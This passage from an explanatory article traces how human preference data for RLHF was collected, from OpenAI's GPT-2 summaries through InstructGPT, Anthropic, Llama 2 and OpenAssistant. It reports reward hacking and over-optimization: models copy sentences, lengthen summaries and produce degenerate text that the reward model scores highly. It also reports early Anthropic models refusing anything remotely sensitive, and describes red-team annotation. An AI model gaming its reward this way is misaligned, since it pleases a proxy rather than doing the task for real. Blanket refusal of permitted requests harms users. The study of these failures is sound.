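| Original GPT-2 | 96.3% | 91.7% | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| GPT-2 after SFT on human summaries | 96.9% | 83.6% | 8 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| GPT-2 after training on annotators' choices | 29.0% | 2.5% | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| GPT-2 after both | 94.0% | 69.6% | 11 of 30 | 20 of 30 |

The accuracy columns suggest that the copying arose partly because a sentence lifted from the article usually stays true. When GPT-2 paraphrased, it often swapped names or merged unrelated sentences. Annotators had instructions to reject invented information, but none about copying. The original model copied occasionally, annotators tended to prefer the accurate results, and reinforcement learning made copying more common.

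This can't be the whole explanation, because annotators also preferred copied text to summaries that people had written. They chose the model's summary over the human one for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. They even preferred the first three sentences of the source text to the human summary, 97% and 89% of the time. The researchers disagreed, because they found the human summaries accurate and better at conveying the overall message.

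OpenAI attributed the annotators' preference for copied sentences to a shortcut. Recognising a copied sentence takes much less time than comparing each claim in a reworded summary with the source text, and an annotator who always picks the summary that copies will rarely choose a false one. The researchers inferred this habit from the annotators' choices and did not observe them at work, and Ziegler and colleagues' paper is more cautious about it than the blog post. With news articles, annotators may also have preferred the opening sentences because journalists put the main points there. But Reddit posts have no such convention, and the preference for their opening sentences was even stronger.

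Scale's tests might not have caught the shortcut even with more time. They measured whether a freelancer agreed with the trusted annotators, so a freelancer who favoured copying would have passed if the trusted annotators favoured it too. The two groups of annotators and researchers also agreed with one another too rarely for a few odd choices to stand out.

The copying model began its summary with the first three words of the post 28.3% of the time, but only 0.2% of the time when the post opened with a word like "hi" or "okay". This selectivity is only weak evidence that the reward model had learned what makes a good summary, because the original GPT-2 skipped such openings too.

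### What OpenAI changed in 2020

Ziegler and colleagues thought data quality limited their results, and they planned to collect future comparisons in batches, one before each round of training. Each batch could take much longer than 30 minutes, which would leave time to check the data.

OpenAI's next summarization project, published in September 2020 and often cited as Stiennon et al., used this approach. It focused on Reddit posts and had annotators compare two summaries at a time instead of four. Annotators recorded their preference on a nine-point scale, which also showed how confident they were. The reward model was still trained only to predict which summary the annotator preferred.

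Most of the changes concerned the annotators. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* describes how the company hired about 80 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and two data-labeling companies, Scale and Lionbridge. OpenAI paid them by the hour, not by the summary, so they earned nothing extra by rushing. New annotators went through training. Afterwards they could ask questions in a shared chat room, and researchers gave them feedback and held one-on-one video calls with them. The researchers had first spent a long time reading summaries themselves to decide what a good one was, and they tracked how often annotators agreed with them throughout the project.

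This produced 64,832 comparisons and took annotators thousands of hours. Even 2,000 hours would be almost two minutes per comparison, roughly 30 times as long as contractors spent on a pair of clips in 2017. At the minimum wage that Christiano and colleagues assumed, 2,000 hours would cost $14,500, or about 22 cents per comparison, compared with less than one cent per pair of clips. The true cost was probably higher, because the hours and the wage are both low guesses and the estimate leaves out the researchers' own time.

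The 60,000 choices from 2019 contained 180,000 winner-loser pairs, almost three times as many as the 2020 data. Yet the 2020 models wrote summaries that annotators preferred to the human-written ones, this time without relying on wholesale copying. OpenAI largely credited the better labels, but the project also used larger models, with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters, and started reinforcement learning from models that had already learned to imitate human summaries. In 2019, that starting point alone had greatly reduced copying.

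The comments on *on learning to summarize*, a critique by the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, include evidence that label quality was not the whole explanation. Gwern, another blogger, had tried the 2019 method on music and personally rated the samples, so the labels matched the intended taste. The model still failed to learn it. Gwern suspected that GPT-2 was too small to learn subtle preferences from so few examples. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) later reproduced OpenAI's Reddit results with open models and found that the gains from this training grew with model size, which fits Gwern's suspicion. Better labels and larger models probably both mattered, but none of these projects separated their effects.

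Another problem, which Nostalgebraist pointed out, was that the people who judged the final summaries were apparently the same people whose choices had trained the model. A model trained on someone's preferences should please that person more than one that wasn't, so a win shows that the training worked but not that anyone else would find the summaries good. Ziegler and colleagues had called this kind of evaluation "perilous" in 2019, and the copying model's 96% win rate over human summaries shows why. The 2020 result is more trustworthy because the researchers kept comparing annotators' judgments with their own.

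Annotators' habits still influenced the models in a way OpenAI had not intended. Annotators tended to prefer longer summaries, and the models learned to write summaries of the maximum length. OpenAI estimated that controlling for length would reduce the larger model's win rate against human summaries from 70% to 65%. This effect is much milder than the copying, and longer summaries may be more useful.

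### What more comparisons bought

OpenAI trained reward models on different amounts of the 2020 data and measured how often each model predicted an annotator's choice on new comparisons. Each doubling of the data raised accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points.

At that rate, going from 8,000 comparisons to 64,000 (three doublings) would add about 3.3 points. The next 1.1 points would require another 64,000 comparisons and thousands more hours of work. The first few thousand comparisons therefore help far more than the same number added later, and a developer with a large dataset may gain more by improving the labels or the model than by collecting more of the same data. The trend also can't continue forever, because no reward model can predict every choice when annotators disagree about which summary is better.

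Accuracy on ordinary comparisons is also an incomplete measure of a reward model, because it only shows how well the scores work on summaries like those in the dataset. Reinforcement learning searches for summaries with unusually high scores, which may differ from those in the dataset.

### When higher scores mean worse summaries

To find out how far a model could be optimized against a reward model, OpenAI trained several models against the same one and varied the penalty for drift. A weaker penalty allowed more optimization. Annotators then judged each model's summaries.

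A moderate amount of optimization improved the summaries. The best ones came from models whose predicted reward was about as high as that of the top 1% of human-written summaries. Further optimization led to over-optimization, in which predicted reward kept rising while annotators liked the summaries less and less. Eventually, people tended to prefer the summaries that the reward model scored lower.

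OpenAI published an example based on a post by a 28-year-old man who wanted to take up gymnastics and wondered whether he was too old. A normally trained model summarized the post accurately in two short sentences. An over-optimized model's summary began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons" and ended with a profane demand to change a policy that the post never mentioned. Nostalgebraist noticed that other over-optimized summaries ended with the same rude phrase.

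No annotator had ever rewarded that phrase. The penalty for drift was too weak, so reinforcement learning produced text that the reward model scored much too high because the comparisons included nothing like it. The copying in 2019 had a different cause. The reward model correctly predicted what annotators would choose, but their choices were the problem. More careful annotators would have helped with the copying, but they could not have prevented over-optimization unless they had also seen the strange summaries.

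This also helps to explain why OpenAI could stop labeling during training. Nostalgebraist was puzzled that a fixed reward model worked in 2020 after it had failed in 2017. A commenter suggested that the 2017 agents had no penalty for drift, so they could move into behaviour that was absent from the reward model's training data. Nostalgebraist agreed that the over-optimized summaries looked like the "bizarre behavior" that Christiano and colleagues had described. A strong enough penalty keeps the model's responses within the range where the existing comparisons are informative. Improving the model much further requires new comparisons between the responses it has learned to write.

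## How were demonstrations and rankings collected for InstructGPT?

The summarization projects could use existing Reddit posts and news articles as prompts, but InstructGPT had no such supply. OpenAI wanted a model that would carry out any instruction a customer typed, but customers seldom typed instructions to GPT-3 because it didn't reliably follow them. Instead, they wrote the start of a document and let GPT-3 continue it. For example, Ouyang and colleagues show a GPT-3 prompt that consists of "Baby name ideas for a boy" and a numbered list that breaks off after Alfred and Theo. A typical prompt for the later InstructGPT models asks for five ideas for regaining enthusiasm for a career.

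### Where the prompts came from

OpenAI paid annotators to write its first prompts, which were of three kinds. For "plain" prompts, annotators could choose any task as long as the tasks varied. "Few-shot" prompts contained an instruction and several worked examples. For the third kind, annotators wrote prompts to match the uses that people had described when they applied for access to GPT-3. To protect the applicants' privacy, a separate annotator first read the applications and turned them into vague task descriptions without identifying details.

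OpenAI trained the first InstructGPT model on the demonstrations for these prompts, using only supervised fine-tuning, and released it in beta in January 2021. Customers could try it in the Playground, a web page for experimenting with OpenAI's models. They now had a reason to type instructions, which became the main source of prompts for the rest of the project. Each time customers switched to an InstructGPT model, OpenAI notified them that it might train on what they typed. OpenAI left out prompts from customers' finished products because informed consent was harder to get for those.

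The researchers removed prompts that shared a long opening with another prompt and kept no more than about 200 from any one organization. Without these limits, a company that sent the same template thousands of times could have dominated the data. According to OpenAI, annotators also removed personal information from the training prompts.

Annotators marked as sensitive 6.9% of the reward model's training prompts, most of which came from customers. They marked only 0.9% of the SFT prompts as sensitive, and annotators had written most of those themselves. Annotators apparently invent few sensitive requests when they can choose the task, so a model trained only on their prompts would see few examples of such requests.

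Customers also wanted a much wider range of help than the earlier projects had covered. In the reward model's data, 45.6% of prompts asked for new text such as a story or an advertisement, 12.4% were open questions, 11.2% asked for ideas and only 4.2% asked for a summary. But for most of the project, OpenAI admitted customers from a waitlist that had started with its own employees, which Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge biased the group towards the company's own networks. About 96% of the prompts were in English.

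### Choosing about 40 annotators

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, half as many as for the 2020 summarization project. Andresen (2022), in *OpenAI's InstructGPT*, a write-up of a talk by Long Ouyang, reports that some were freelancers OpenAI found itself and others came from Scale AI. None were programmers. The researchers kept the team small so they could communicate closely with people who did the work full-time.

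Candidates took a screening test with four parts:

1. **Flagging sensitive text.** Candidates marked prompts and responses that might provoke strong negative feelings, such as violent, sexual or political text. The researchers measured how often these marks matched their own.
2. **Ranking responses.** Candidates ranked several model responses to customers' prompts, and the researchers again measured agreement with their own rankings.
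3. **Writing demonstrations.** Candidates answered a small set of sensitive prompts that needed a careful reply. The researchers rated each answer from 1 to 7.
4. **Assessing their own knowledge.** Candidates listed the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to identify sensitive speech. OpenAI could not legally hire by demographic group, so it used these answers to assemble a team that covered many areas.

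The soft cutoffs were 75% agreement on flagging and on ranking, and an average of 6 out of 7 for writing. The fourth part had no objective score, so the researchers made the final selection by judgment, using anonymized results.

Two of the four parts rewarded candidates for agreeing with the researchers. That probably made the data more consistent, but it also means that the annotators' preferences were partly OpenAI's own before they labeled any training data. Ouyang and colleagues write that the models are aligned to the researchers' preferences as well as the annotators', because the researchers wrote the instructions and answered questions about difficult cases.

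Nineteen annotators answered a voluntary survey. About 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. Roughly three quarters were under 35, and almost 90% had a university degree. Almost 90% also agreed that the pay was fair, although unhappy annotators may have been less likely to reply. The paper doesn't give a rate of pay. Geo News' *$15/hour contractors fuelling ChatGPT's power* reports that contractors training OpenAI's systems earned from $15 an hour without benefits. Ouyang and colleagues thank one of these contractors, Alexej Savreux, by name as an annotator. The article is about work on ChatGPT, which came later, so the InstructGPT rate may have been different.

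### What the instructions asked for

The researchers trained and supported new annotators the same way as in the 2020 summarization project. They wrote detailed instructions for each task and revised them throughout the InstructGPT project when annotators found them confusing or when the researchers changed their minds about what made a good response.

The published excerpt of the labeling instructions comes from the final evaluation, in which annotators judged the finished models. Annotators were to look for responses that were helpful, truthful and harmless, and the excerpt explains each term with examples. A helpful response answers the question the person meant to ask, doesn't ramble, and doesn't assume that "football" means the American game. A truthful summary adds nothing to the source. If someone asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, a truthful response corrects the premise instead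 of saying "It's not totally clear." A harmless response avoids abuse, dangerous advice and unrequested violent or sexual content.

These goals can conflict, so the instructions ranked them. Truthfulness and harmlessness usually came before helpfulness. Annotators could still prefer a much more helpful response if it was only slightly less truthful or harmless and did not concern a high-stakes matter, such as medical advice or a loan application. In borderline cases, they were to ask themselves which response they would rather get from a customer assistant.

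For the training data, annotators instead put helpfulness to the user first, so OpenAI trained its models towards a different standard from the one it tested them against. Suppose a customer asks for a persuasive article based on a false claim, and the two responses are the article and a polite refusal. An annotator following the training priority would probably rank the article higher, while one following the evaluation priority would probably choose the refusal.

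The researchers knowingly chose not to put harmlessness first in training, because that would have meant teaching the model to refuse some requests, and they had not yet decided which ones. Which requests a model should refuse depends on the product, since a toxic sentence that is unacceptable from a customer assistant may be useful for training a toxicity filter. They also worried that a model trained to refuse might turn down innocent requests.

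The effect of this choice shows up in a test of toxic language. Researchers gave the models the beginnings of sentences, with an instruction about how to continue, and an automatic tool scored the results for toxicity. For the largest models, the average scores were:

| Instruction | GPT-3 | After SFT | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be polite, respectful and unbiased | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.196 |
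| Be as biased and offensive as possible | 0.285 | 0.256 | 0.400 |

InstructGPT was less toxic than GPT-3 when told to be respectful and considerably more toxic when told to be offensive. It had become better at following instructions, including bad ones. The SFT model did not show the same increase in toxicity when told to be offensive, which suggests that the increase came from reinforcement learning on the annotators' rankings. Annotators consistently ranking obedient responses above disobedient ones would explain this, but the researchers did not test that explanation directly.

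Annotators were also instructed to reward humility about uncertain matters, and Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this is partly why InstructGPT hedged so much. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, it wrote that there was no accurate way to predict the result and listed several unknown factors, even though the pumpkin would almost certainly be destroyed.

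### How much data annotators produced

Most of the responses that annotators ranked came from SFT models, and some from models already trained with reinforcement learning. Annotators scored and ranked the responses and answered yes-or-no questions about each one, such as whether it invented facts, ignored the instruction or gave harmful advice. The researchers originally also asked whether the response was "potentially harmful", but dropped that question because annotators had to speculate about how someone would use the text.

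Usually only one annotator ranked each set of responses, because collecting several rankings was expensive. Annotators agreed with each other about 73% of the time, so a second annotator would have disagreed with many of the first one's choices.

The project produced three training datasets:

| Dataset | Prompts from annotators | Prompts from customers | Total prompts | What annotators added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
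| Supervised fine-tuning | 11,295 | 1,430 | 12,725 | A response |
| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | 33,207 | A ranking of 4 to 9 responses |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 | 31,144 | Nothing |

Annotators wrote 89% of the prompts for the demonstrations, while customers supplied 80% of the prompts in the reward model's data. In the conference version of their paper, Ouyang and colleagues describe the prompts as coming primarily from customers, with a small number from annotators. That description is fair for the reinforcement learning data and less exact for the reward model's data, but wrong for the demonstrations.

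Annotators thought up and answered fewer than 12,725 separate tasks, because OpenAI turned many of the few-shot prompts into several training items each. Suppose an annotator wrote the instruction "Give the sentiment for a tweet" and added five tweets, each labeled "Positive" or "Negative". The software could put the first four tweets and their labels in the prompt, along with the fifth tweet, and use the fifth label as the response. Doing the same with each of the other labels would give five demonstrations from one instruction. Ouyang and colleagues don't report how many of the 11,295 items came from this process, so the number of distinct instructions is unknown.

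The reward model's training set had 33,207 prompts. People sometimes quote this figure as the number of comparisons, which understates the data. At 6 to 36 pairs per ranking, 33,207 full rankings would contain between about 199,000 and 1.2 million pairs. The reward model trained on somewhat fewer, because the researchers discarded ties. How much annotators read is perhaps a better measure of the work. They read between 133,000 and 299,000 responses for this dataset, compared with about 130,000 summaries for the 64,832 comparisons in the 2020 project. They also ranked responses to another 17,887 prompts, which the researchers held out of training to check the reward model.

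OpenAI trained several models with reinforcement learning, for which it needed only the prompts. Each model wrote 256,000 responses during training, about eight per prompt, and the reward model scored them all. Reading one model's responses would have taken annotators about as long as they had spent on the entire ranking dataset.

### Most demonstrations were a sentence or two

The demonstrations were short. These figures, in tokens, include the items held out for validation:

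| Who wrote the prompt | Number | Mean prompt | Median prompt | Mean demonstration | Median demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 12,845 | 437 | 324 | 38 | 18 |
| Customers | 1,533 | 153 | 67 | 88 | 39 |

Half of the demonstrations for annotators' prompts were 18 tokens (about 13 English words) or shorter, and a quarter were nine tokens or fewer. The few-shot items probably explain much of this. Their prompts are long because they include worked examples, but a response may be a single word such as "Positive".

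The demonstrations for customers' prompts better reflect the work of answering real requests. Their median length was about 30 words, or a couple of sentences, and a quarter were 88 tokens or longer. Customers supplied only 11% of the prompts with demonstrations, but the answers to those prompts made up about 22% of the demonstration text.

The demonstrations contain about 620,000 tokens in total, or perhaps 470,000 words. That is roughly the length of five novels, a tiny amount of text for a model with 175 billion parameters. It was enough to be useful because GPT-3's most obvious fault in 2021 was that it often didn't attempt the task at all, and annotators could demonstrate an attempt in a sentence or two of plain English, without specialist knowledge.

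InstructGPT's performance on computer code supports this reading. The annotators weren't programmers, and code was rare in the fine-tuning data. Yet when a prompt asked about the purpose of a list in a short Python function, InstructGPT explained it in ordinary sentences, though with a mistake, while GPT-3 made up four multiple-choice options. GPT-3 answered the same question about half the time, so part of InstructGPT's improvement was probably that it answered more consistently. The example is only suggestive, because the researchers chose it to illustrate the point and did not measure coding ability systematically.

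### Which models annotators preferred

To compare the models, annotators judged responses to prompts from customers whose data had not appeared in training. Plain GPT-3 came last. It did better with a carefully chosen prefix, which is text placed before the customer's prompt to get the model to follow instructions. The SFT model did better still, and the models trained with RLHF came first.

Two of the researchers each spent an hour experimenting with GPT-3 to find a prefix, and the prefix that earned the highest scores from the reward model won. This makes the prompted GPT-3 a reasonable baseline, though a longer search might have found a better prefix.

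Annotators preferred the largest InstructGPT model to plain GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, to GPT-3 with the prefix 71% of the time, and to the SFT model 73% of the time. The last two figures are too close to show whether SFT or the prefix helped GPT-3 more, but when annotators compared those two models directly, they favored the SFT model.

In the best-known result, annotators preferred the responses of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. For this kind of use, a few tens of thousands of prompts with human labels had improved the responses more than a hundredfold increase in parameters. Annotators preferred the smaller model because they were judging whether a response helped with the customer's request, and the larger GPT-3 often failed at that for reasons unrelated to knowledge. The smaller model did not have more knowledge than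 the larger one. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tend to elicit common misconceptions, it did slightly worse than even the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-3.

InstructGPT also improved on some less subjective measures. On tasks such as summarization, where the response should use only information in the prompt, the InstructGPT models made something up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

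The InstructGPT evaluation dealt better than the 2020 project with the objection that a model will naturally please the people who trained it. OpenAI hired a second group of annotators who had produced no training data and had not taken the screening test. This group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the first. The researchers also divided the original annotators into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted the remaining group's choices with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for the groups they were trained on. The annotators' individual quirks therefore explain little of the result. But the second group came from the same two suppliers as the first, so this is weaker evidence about people in general.

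The prompts could also have favored InstructGPT, because customers had written them for earlier InstructGPT models. The results were much the same when annotators judged responses to prompts that customers had written for GPT-3, although the larger InstructGPT models did slightly worse on these prompts.

In January 2022, OpenAI made InstructGPT the default on its API, which lets customers' software use its models. OpenAI noted at the time that the deployed versions used the same human data as those in the paper but a slightly different training method. According to *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, a LessWrong forum post, the company later disclosed that it had trained a subsequent model, text-davinci-002, without reinforcement learning. It had instead used supervised fine-tuning on annotators' demonstrations and on model responses that annotators had rated 7 out of 7. Rating responses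 individually avoided the main risk of reusing winning responses as demonstrations. OpenAI returned to RLHF with PPO for text-davinci-003.

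## How did preference datasets grow to more than a million comparisons?

InstructGPT's annotators mostly ranked responses to prompts that customers had written, while annotators for the AI company Anthropic wrote their own prompts as they chatted with a model. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), the annotator typed a message, such as a question or a request to rewrite some text, and the model gave two responses. The annotator picked one, and the conversation continued from there.

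A typical conversation gave about four comparisons. This was efficient because the annotator had written half of the conversation and already knew the rest, so each further comparison required reading only two new responses.

Anthropic did no supervised fine-tuning on human-written responses. It started from a 52-billion-parameter model that it had trained to behave as if example conversations with a good assistant preceded every user message. Bai and colleagues regard this technique, called context distillation, as closer to prompting than to fine-tuning. Annotators therefore spent almost all their time chatting with models and choosing between responses. Late in the project, some annotators could also edit a response, and Anthropic recorded the edited version as preferred to the original. These pairs made up less than 10% of the comparisons from that period.

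### Choosing the worse response on purpose

Annotators had two tasks. In the helpfulness task, they asked for help with anything a model can do in text, and chose the more helpful and honest response. In the red-teaming task, they tried to make the model misbehave, for example by asking it to help plan a bank robbery, and chose the more *harmful* response. For the red-teaming comparisons, Anthropic trained the reward model to prefer the response the annotator had rejected.

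Anthropic chose this rule so that annotators could explore a weakness fully, which suited its other research on harmful behaviour. But the rule left a gap in the training data. Suppose an annotator asks for help with a robbery, and one response refuses while the other offers a few tips. The annotator picks the tips, so the conversation continues with an assistant that has already complied. Later comparisons are mostly between two bad responses. The reward model learns which of them is worse, but the data rarely shows how a good assistant would handle the rest of such a conversation.

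This affected the trained models. Earlier in the project, many of them gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive, and recommended professional help to users who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues think these models had trained too much on harmlessness and not enough on helpfulness. A model can score well on nearly every red-teaming prompt by recognising harmful requests and replying "I can't answer that", which is much easier to learn than helping people well. The researchers would have preferred a model that explained why a request was harmful and perhaps talked the person out of it, which they called "hostage negotiation", but their data contained few examples.

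They partly solved the problem by using more helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning, and they advised other developers to have annotators choose the better response in both tasks. But in early versions of the experiment, having to provoke harmful behaviour while picking the least harmful response confused some annotators, and they made mistakes.

Helpfulness and harmlessness also conflict under any selection rule, because a detailed answer to a dangerous question is both helpful and harmful. Reward models that Anthropic trained mainly on one kind of comparison therefore did much worse than chance on the other. Training on both kinds together worked, and larger reward models handled the mixture better.

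### Checking annotators' writing instead of their choices

Anthropic recruited most of its annotators on Mechanical Turk (MTurk), Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, inviting US workers who held the site's "Masters" qualification. About 20 people produced roughly 80% of the early data, so the researchers evaluated only them, reading samples of their conversations and keeping those whose messages were sophisticated and varied. They also hired annotators on Upwork after similarly light vetting. Eventually, about 30 people, half from each site, got the high-priority work, while other MTurk workers mainly did red-teaming.

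Anthropic paid MTurk workers by the task and Upwork workers by the hour. MTurk workers finished conversations faster, took on more work, and produced 80% to 85% of the regular group's comparisons in a typical week. Bai and colleagues found it easier to get very high-quality conversations from people paid by the hour. When MTurk workers pointed out that a slower model was costing them money, Anthropic raised the rate for tasks that used it.

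OpenAI had screened its annotators for agreement with the researchers. Anthropic assumed instead that people who wrote well and started interesting discussions would also judge responses well. It gave annotators some guidance, including a warning not to reward false statements, but largely let them decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant.

Bai and colleagues had practical reasons for not checking annotators' choices. They tried having annotators review one another's conversations, but people who discussed difficult subjects got lower agreement scores because the responses were harder to tell apart, so checking agreement would have penalised some of the best contributors. The models also changed so often that scores from different weeks weren't comparable.

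Still, the assumption about good writers remains unproven. The researchers later found that they agreed with their annotators only about 63% of the time. Annotators also often preferred responses with broken web links, which they could have detected by clicking. The models improved anyway, which shows that rough labels can be useful in large numbers, but checking them might still have been worthwhile.

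### Three phases of data

Anthropic collected its comparisons in three phases, each with better models than the last:

| Phase | Source of the responses | Helpfulness comparisons | Red-teaming comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | The context-distilled model | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Rejection sampling | The same model, with a reward model selecting from (usually) 16 candidates | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Online | RLHF models, updated about weekly for five weeks | 22,000 | 0 |

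Anthropic's total is about 162,000 comparisons. Annotators made more choices than this, but they could mark how strongly they preferred a response, and Anthropic left out all choices with the weakest marking.

The later phases addressed a weakness in the reward model. Bai and colleagues demonstrated this weakness by splitting the comparisons from the first two phases in half and training a reward model on each half. They then trained an assistant against one and used the other as an independent check. The two models' scores agreed for roughly the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the assistant was over-optimized, as in OpenAI's 2020 summaries, and the reward model used in training scored it higher than the independent one did.

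The researchers blamed a shortage of comparisons between very good responses. The base model seldom wrote such responses, so a reward model trained on its output had little basis for ranking them. A better assistant writes more of them, which lets annotators supply the missing comparisons. The 2017 experiments with Pong had suggested the same remedy.

To test whether comparisons collected from improved models were more useful, Bai and colleagues trained two assistants on equal amounts of helpfulness data. One used only the 44,000 base comparisons, and the other used about 15,000 from each phase. Annotators clearly preferred the assistant trained on the mixture. This is good evidence for collecting new comparisons as a model improves, but the researchers point out that the annotators probably also got better over the course of the project, which may partly explain the result.

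### Fourteen weekly batches at Meta

Meta turned weekly collection into a much larger operation for Llama 2. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *LLAMA 2*, report that the company collected 1,418,091 comparisons in 14 batches:

| Batch | Comparisons | Batch | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,561 | 8 | 95,235 |
| 2 | 17,072 | 9 | 127,235 |
| 3 | 30,146 | 10 | 136,729 |
| 4 | 36,206 | 11 | 136,868 |
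| 5 | 49,375 | 12 | 181,293 |
| 6 | 57,746 | 13 | 210,881 |
| 7 | 84,388 | 14 | 249,356 |

Anthropic collected about 4,400 comparisons in an average week of its online phase, and Meta's first batch was only slightly larger. By batch 12, Meta was collecting more in a week than Anthropic had in its whole project. Touvron and colleagues attribute the growth to hiring more annotators and to the annotators getting faster with practice. Each comparison also took more work, because Meta asked for longer conversations and the models' average response grew from 159 tokens in the first batch to 259 in the last.

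For each comparison, an annotator wrote a prompt and chose between two responses. The responses were less alike because they came from two variants of the model with different randomness settings. The annotator also rated how much better the chosen response was, on a four-level scale from significantly better to negligibly better (or unsure). Meta considered other formats but settled on pairs mainly because they produce the greatest variety of prompts. An InstructGPT annotator who ranked nine responses produced 36 pairs, all about one prompt, while a Meta annotator who read about as many responses would have covered four or five prompts.

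Like Anthropic, Meta collected helpfulness and safety comparisons separately, and its safety annotators wrote prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour. Unlike Anthropic's, they chose the better response, and they also recorded whether each response was safe. In 18% of the safety comparisons, only the preferred response was safe. Both were safe in 47%, and both were unsafe in 35%. Meta discarded any comparison in which the annotator had preferred an unsafe response to a safe one.

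The comparisons alone didn't show that more than a third of the preferred responses were unsafe. Adding the safety labels to the reward model's training objective raised the share of unsafe responses it caught from 73% to 90%, at the threshold Meta used. Its accuracy at predicting annotators' choices barely changed, from 63.7% to 64.5%. Meta also trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, so that neither had to balance both goals.

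### Why Meta kept collecting

Meta needed new batches of comparisons because Llama 2 kept changing. The company trained five successive RLHF versions of the model, each with better reward models and more prompts than the last. Touvron and colleagues warn that a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly when the assistant starts writing responses unlike those the reward model was trained on. They therefore collected comparisons between responses from the latest versions before each new round of tuning.

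Suppose, for example, that the first version often ignores half of a request. Annotators' choices teach the reward model to favour complete answers. A few versions later, nearly every response is complete, and users care more about whether the explanation is clear or the tone suits the question. The old comparisons contain little information about such differences, since completeness decided most of them. (Progress also made the choices harder, and more of them ended up marked as negligibly better or unsure.)

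Meta started its reward models on public datasets, including Anthropic's and OpenAI's, which consist of responses from other companies' models. It kept these comparisons after collecting new data. It found no sign that they did harm, and thought their variety might make the reward model harder to exploit. Including the public data, Meta had 2.9 million comparisons.

Meta's reward models were still gaining accuracy from more data when it trained them on all the preference data it had collected. Meta stopped collecting demonstrations after 27,540 and shifted its annotation effort to comparisons.

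### What the comparisons may have cost

In Interconnects' *Llama 2* (2023), a blog post from the week of the release, Lambert used typical vendor prices to estimate, from outside Meta, that the company's preference data would have cost about $25 million. That figure appears in the post's summary, but the main text contains both $20 million and "$8million+". According to a note at the top, Lambert had at first counted prompts instead of comparisons, which put the estimate off by a factor of two.

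At $25 million, each comparison would have cost Meta about $17.60. Some of OpenAI's contractors earned $15 an hour, and at that wage, $17.60 would pay for 70 minutes of work. Reading two average responses (roughly 350 words in total) and writing a short prompt should take a small fraction of that time, even with some fact-checking. If the estimate is right, either Meta's annotators earned far more than $15 an hour, or most of the money went to recruitment, management, checking and the vendors' profits. But the estimate may be too high. At $8 million, each comparison would have cost $5.64.

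Smaller buyers sign the same kind of contract. Lambert describes a typical small one as costing about $500,000 for weekly deliveries over six weeks. At $17.60 each, that would buy about 28,000 comparisons, roughly a ninth of Meta's final weekly batch. Buyers can expect to discard more of the early batches, while they and the vendor are still working out the instructions.

### Volunteers wrote both sides of the conversation

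OpenAssistant, a project organised largely online, tried to build a public alternative with unpaid volunteers. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) reports that more than 13,500 people contributed. Some wrote prompts, while others replied as the assistant or wrote the user's next message. Each message could have several replies, so conversations branched. Other volunteers ranked the assistant's replies to the same message, and software merged their rankings into one order.

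In a conversation tree, any path from the opening prompt to an assistant's response can serve as a demonstration for supervised fine-tuning, and the ranked responses at a branching point can serve as preference comparisons for RLHF.

The dataset has 161,443 messages, 8,576 of them synthetic, in 35 languages, but most of its trees are incomplete. Of the 66,497 trees, 52,159 consist of a single prompt with no reply. Volunteers liked writing prompts and submitted many more than others could answer, so a lottery determined which ones would continue. Only 10,968 trees were complete, and they contain 92,365 messages.

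The site encouraged harder work by giving more points for answering a prompt than for writing one, and extra points if other volunteers ranked the answer highly. Moderators watched a "Trollboard", which listed the users with the most complaints against them. A few enthusiasts still wrote a large share of the messages. In a survey with 270 responses, 89% of volunteers were men, and the median age was 26.

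The rankings had a more basic limitation as training data for a reward model. People had written most of the responses, so the reward model was trained on human writing but then used to score a model's writing. RLHF had mixed results on a 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model. The model's rating in head-to-head contests rose from 979 to 1,068, but its score on a programming test fell from 0.20 to 0.15, and its result on a third set of tests hardly changed. Kilcher and colleagues suspected that the human-written responses were partly responsible, and planned to collect rankings of their own models' responses. They hadn't tested this explanation, but it fits Anthropic's and Meta's experience.

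### Comparing the volumes

These are the main early datasets, with the unit behind each count:

| Project | Year | Annotators | Demonstrations | Preference data | Unit of preference data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-2 summaries | 2019 | Scale AI freelancers | None newly written | 60,000 for each main model | Choice of the best of four |
| OpenAI, Reddit summaries | 2020 | About 80 contractors | None newly written; used existing Reddit summaries | 64,832 | Pair |
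| InstructGPT | 2022 | About 40 contractors | 12,725 | 33,207 | Ranking of four to nine |
| Anthropic | 2022 | About 30 regulars, plus other MTurk workers | None | About 162,000 | Pair, about four per conversation |
| OpenAssistant | 2023 | Over 13,500 volunteers | 69,614 assistant messages | Rankings in 10,968 complete trees | Ranking of two or more |
| Llama 2 | 2023 | Vendors' annotators | 27,540 | 1,418,091 | Pair |

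InstructGPT's figure of 33,207 counts prompts and is about half the figure for OpenAI's Reddit summaries, but its rankings contain between 199,000 and 1.2 million pairs. OpenAI may therefore have had a million pairs before Meta did, though from far fewer prompts. Llama 2 was new in collecting a million separate choices between newly written pairs of responses.

Published counts of the same dataset can differ even when they use the same unit. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) reports 64,832 comparisons for OpenAI's Reddit summaries. Touvron and colleagues list 176,625 for the same public dataset, nearly three times as many.

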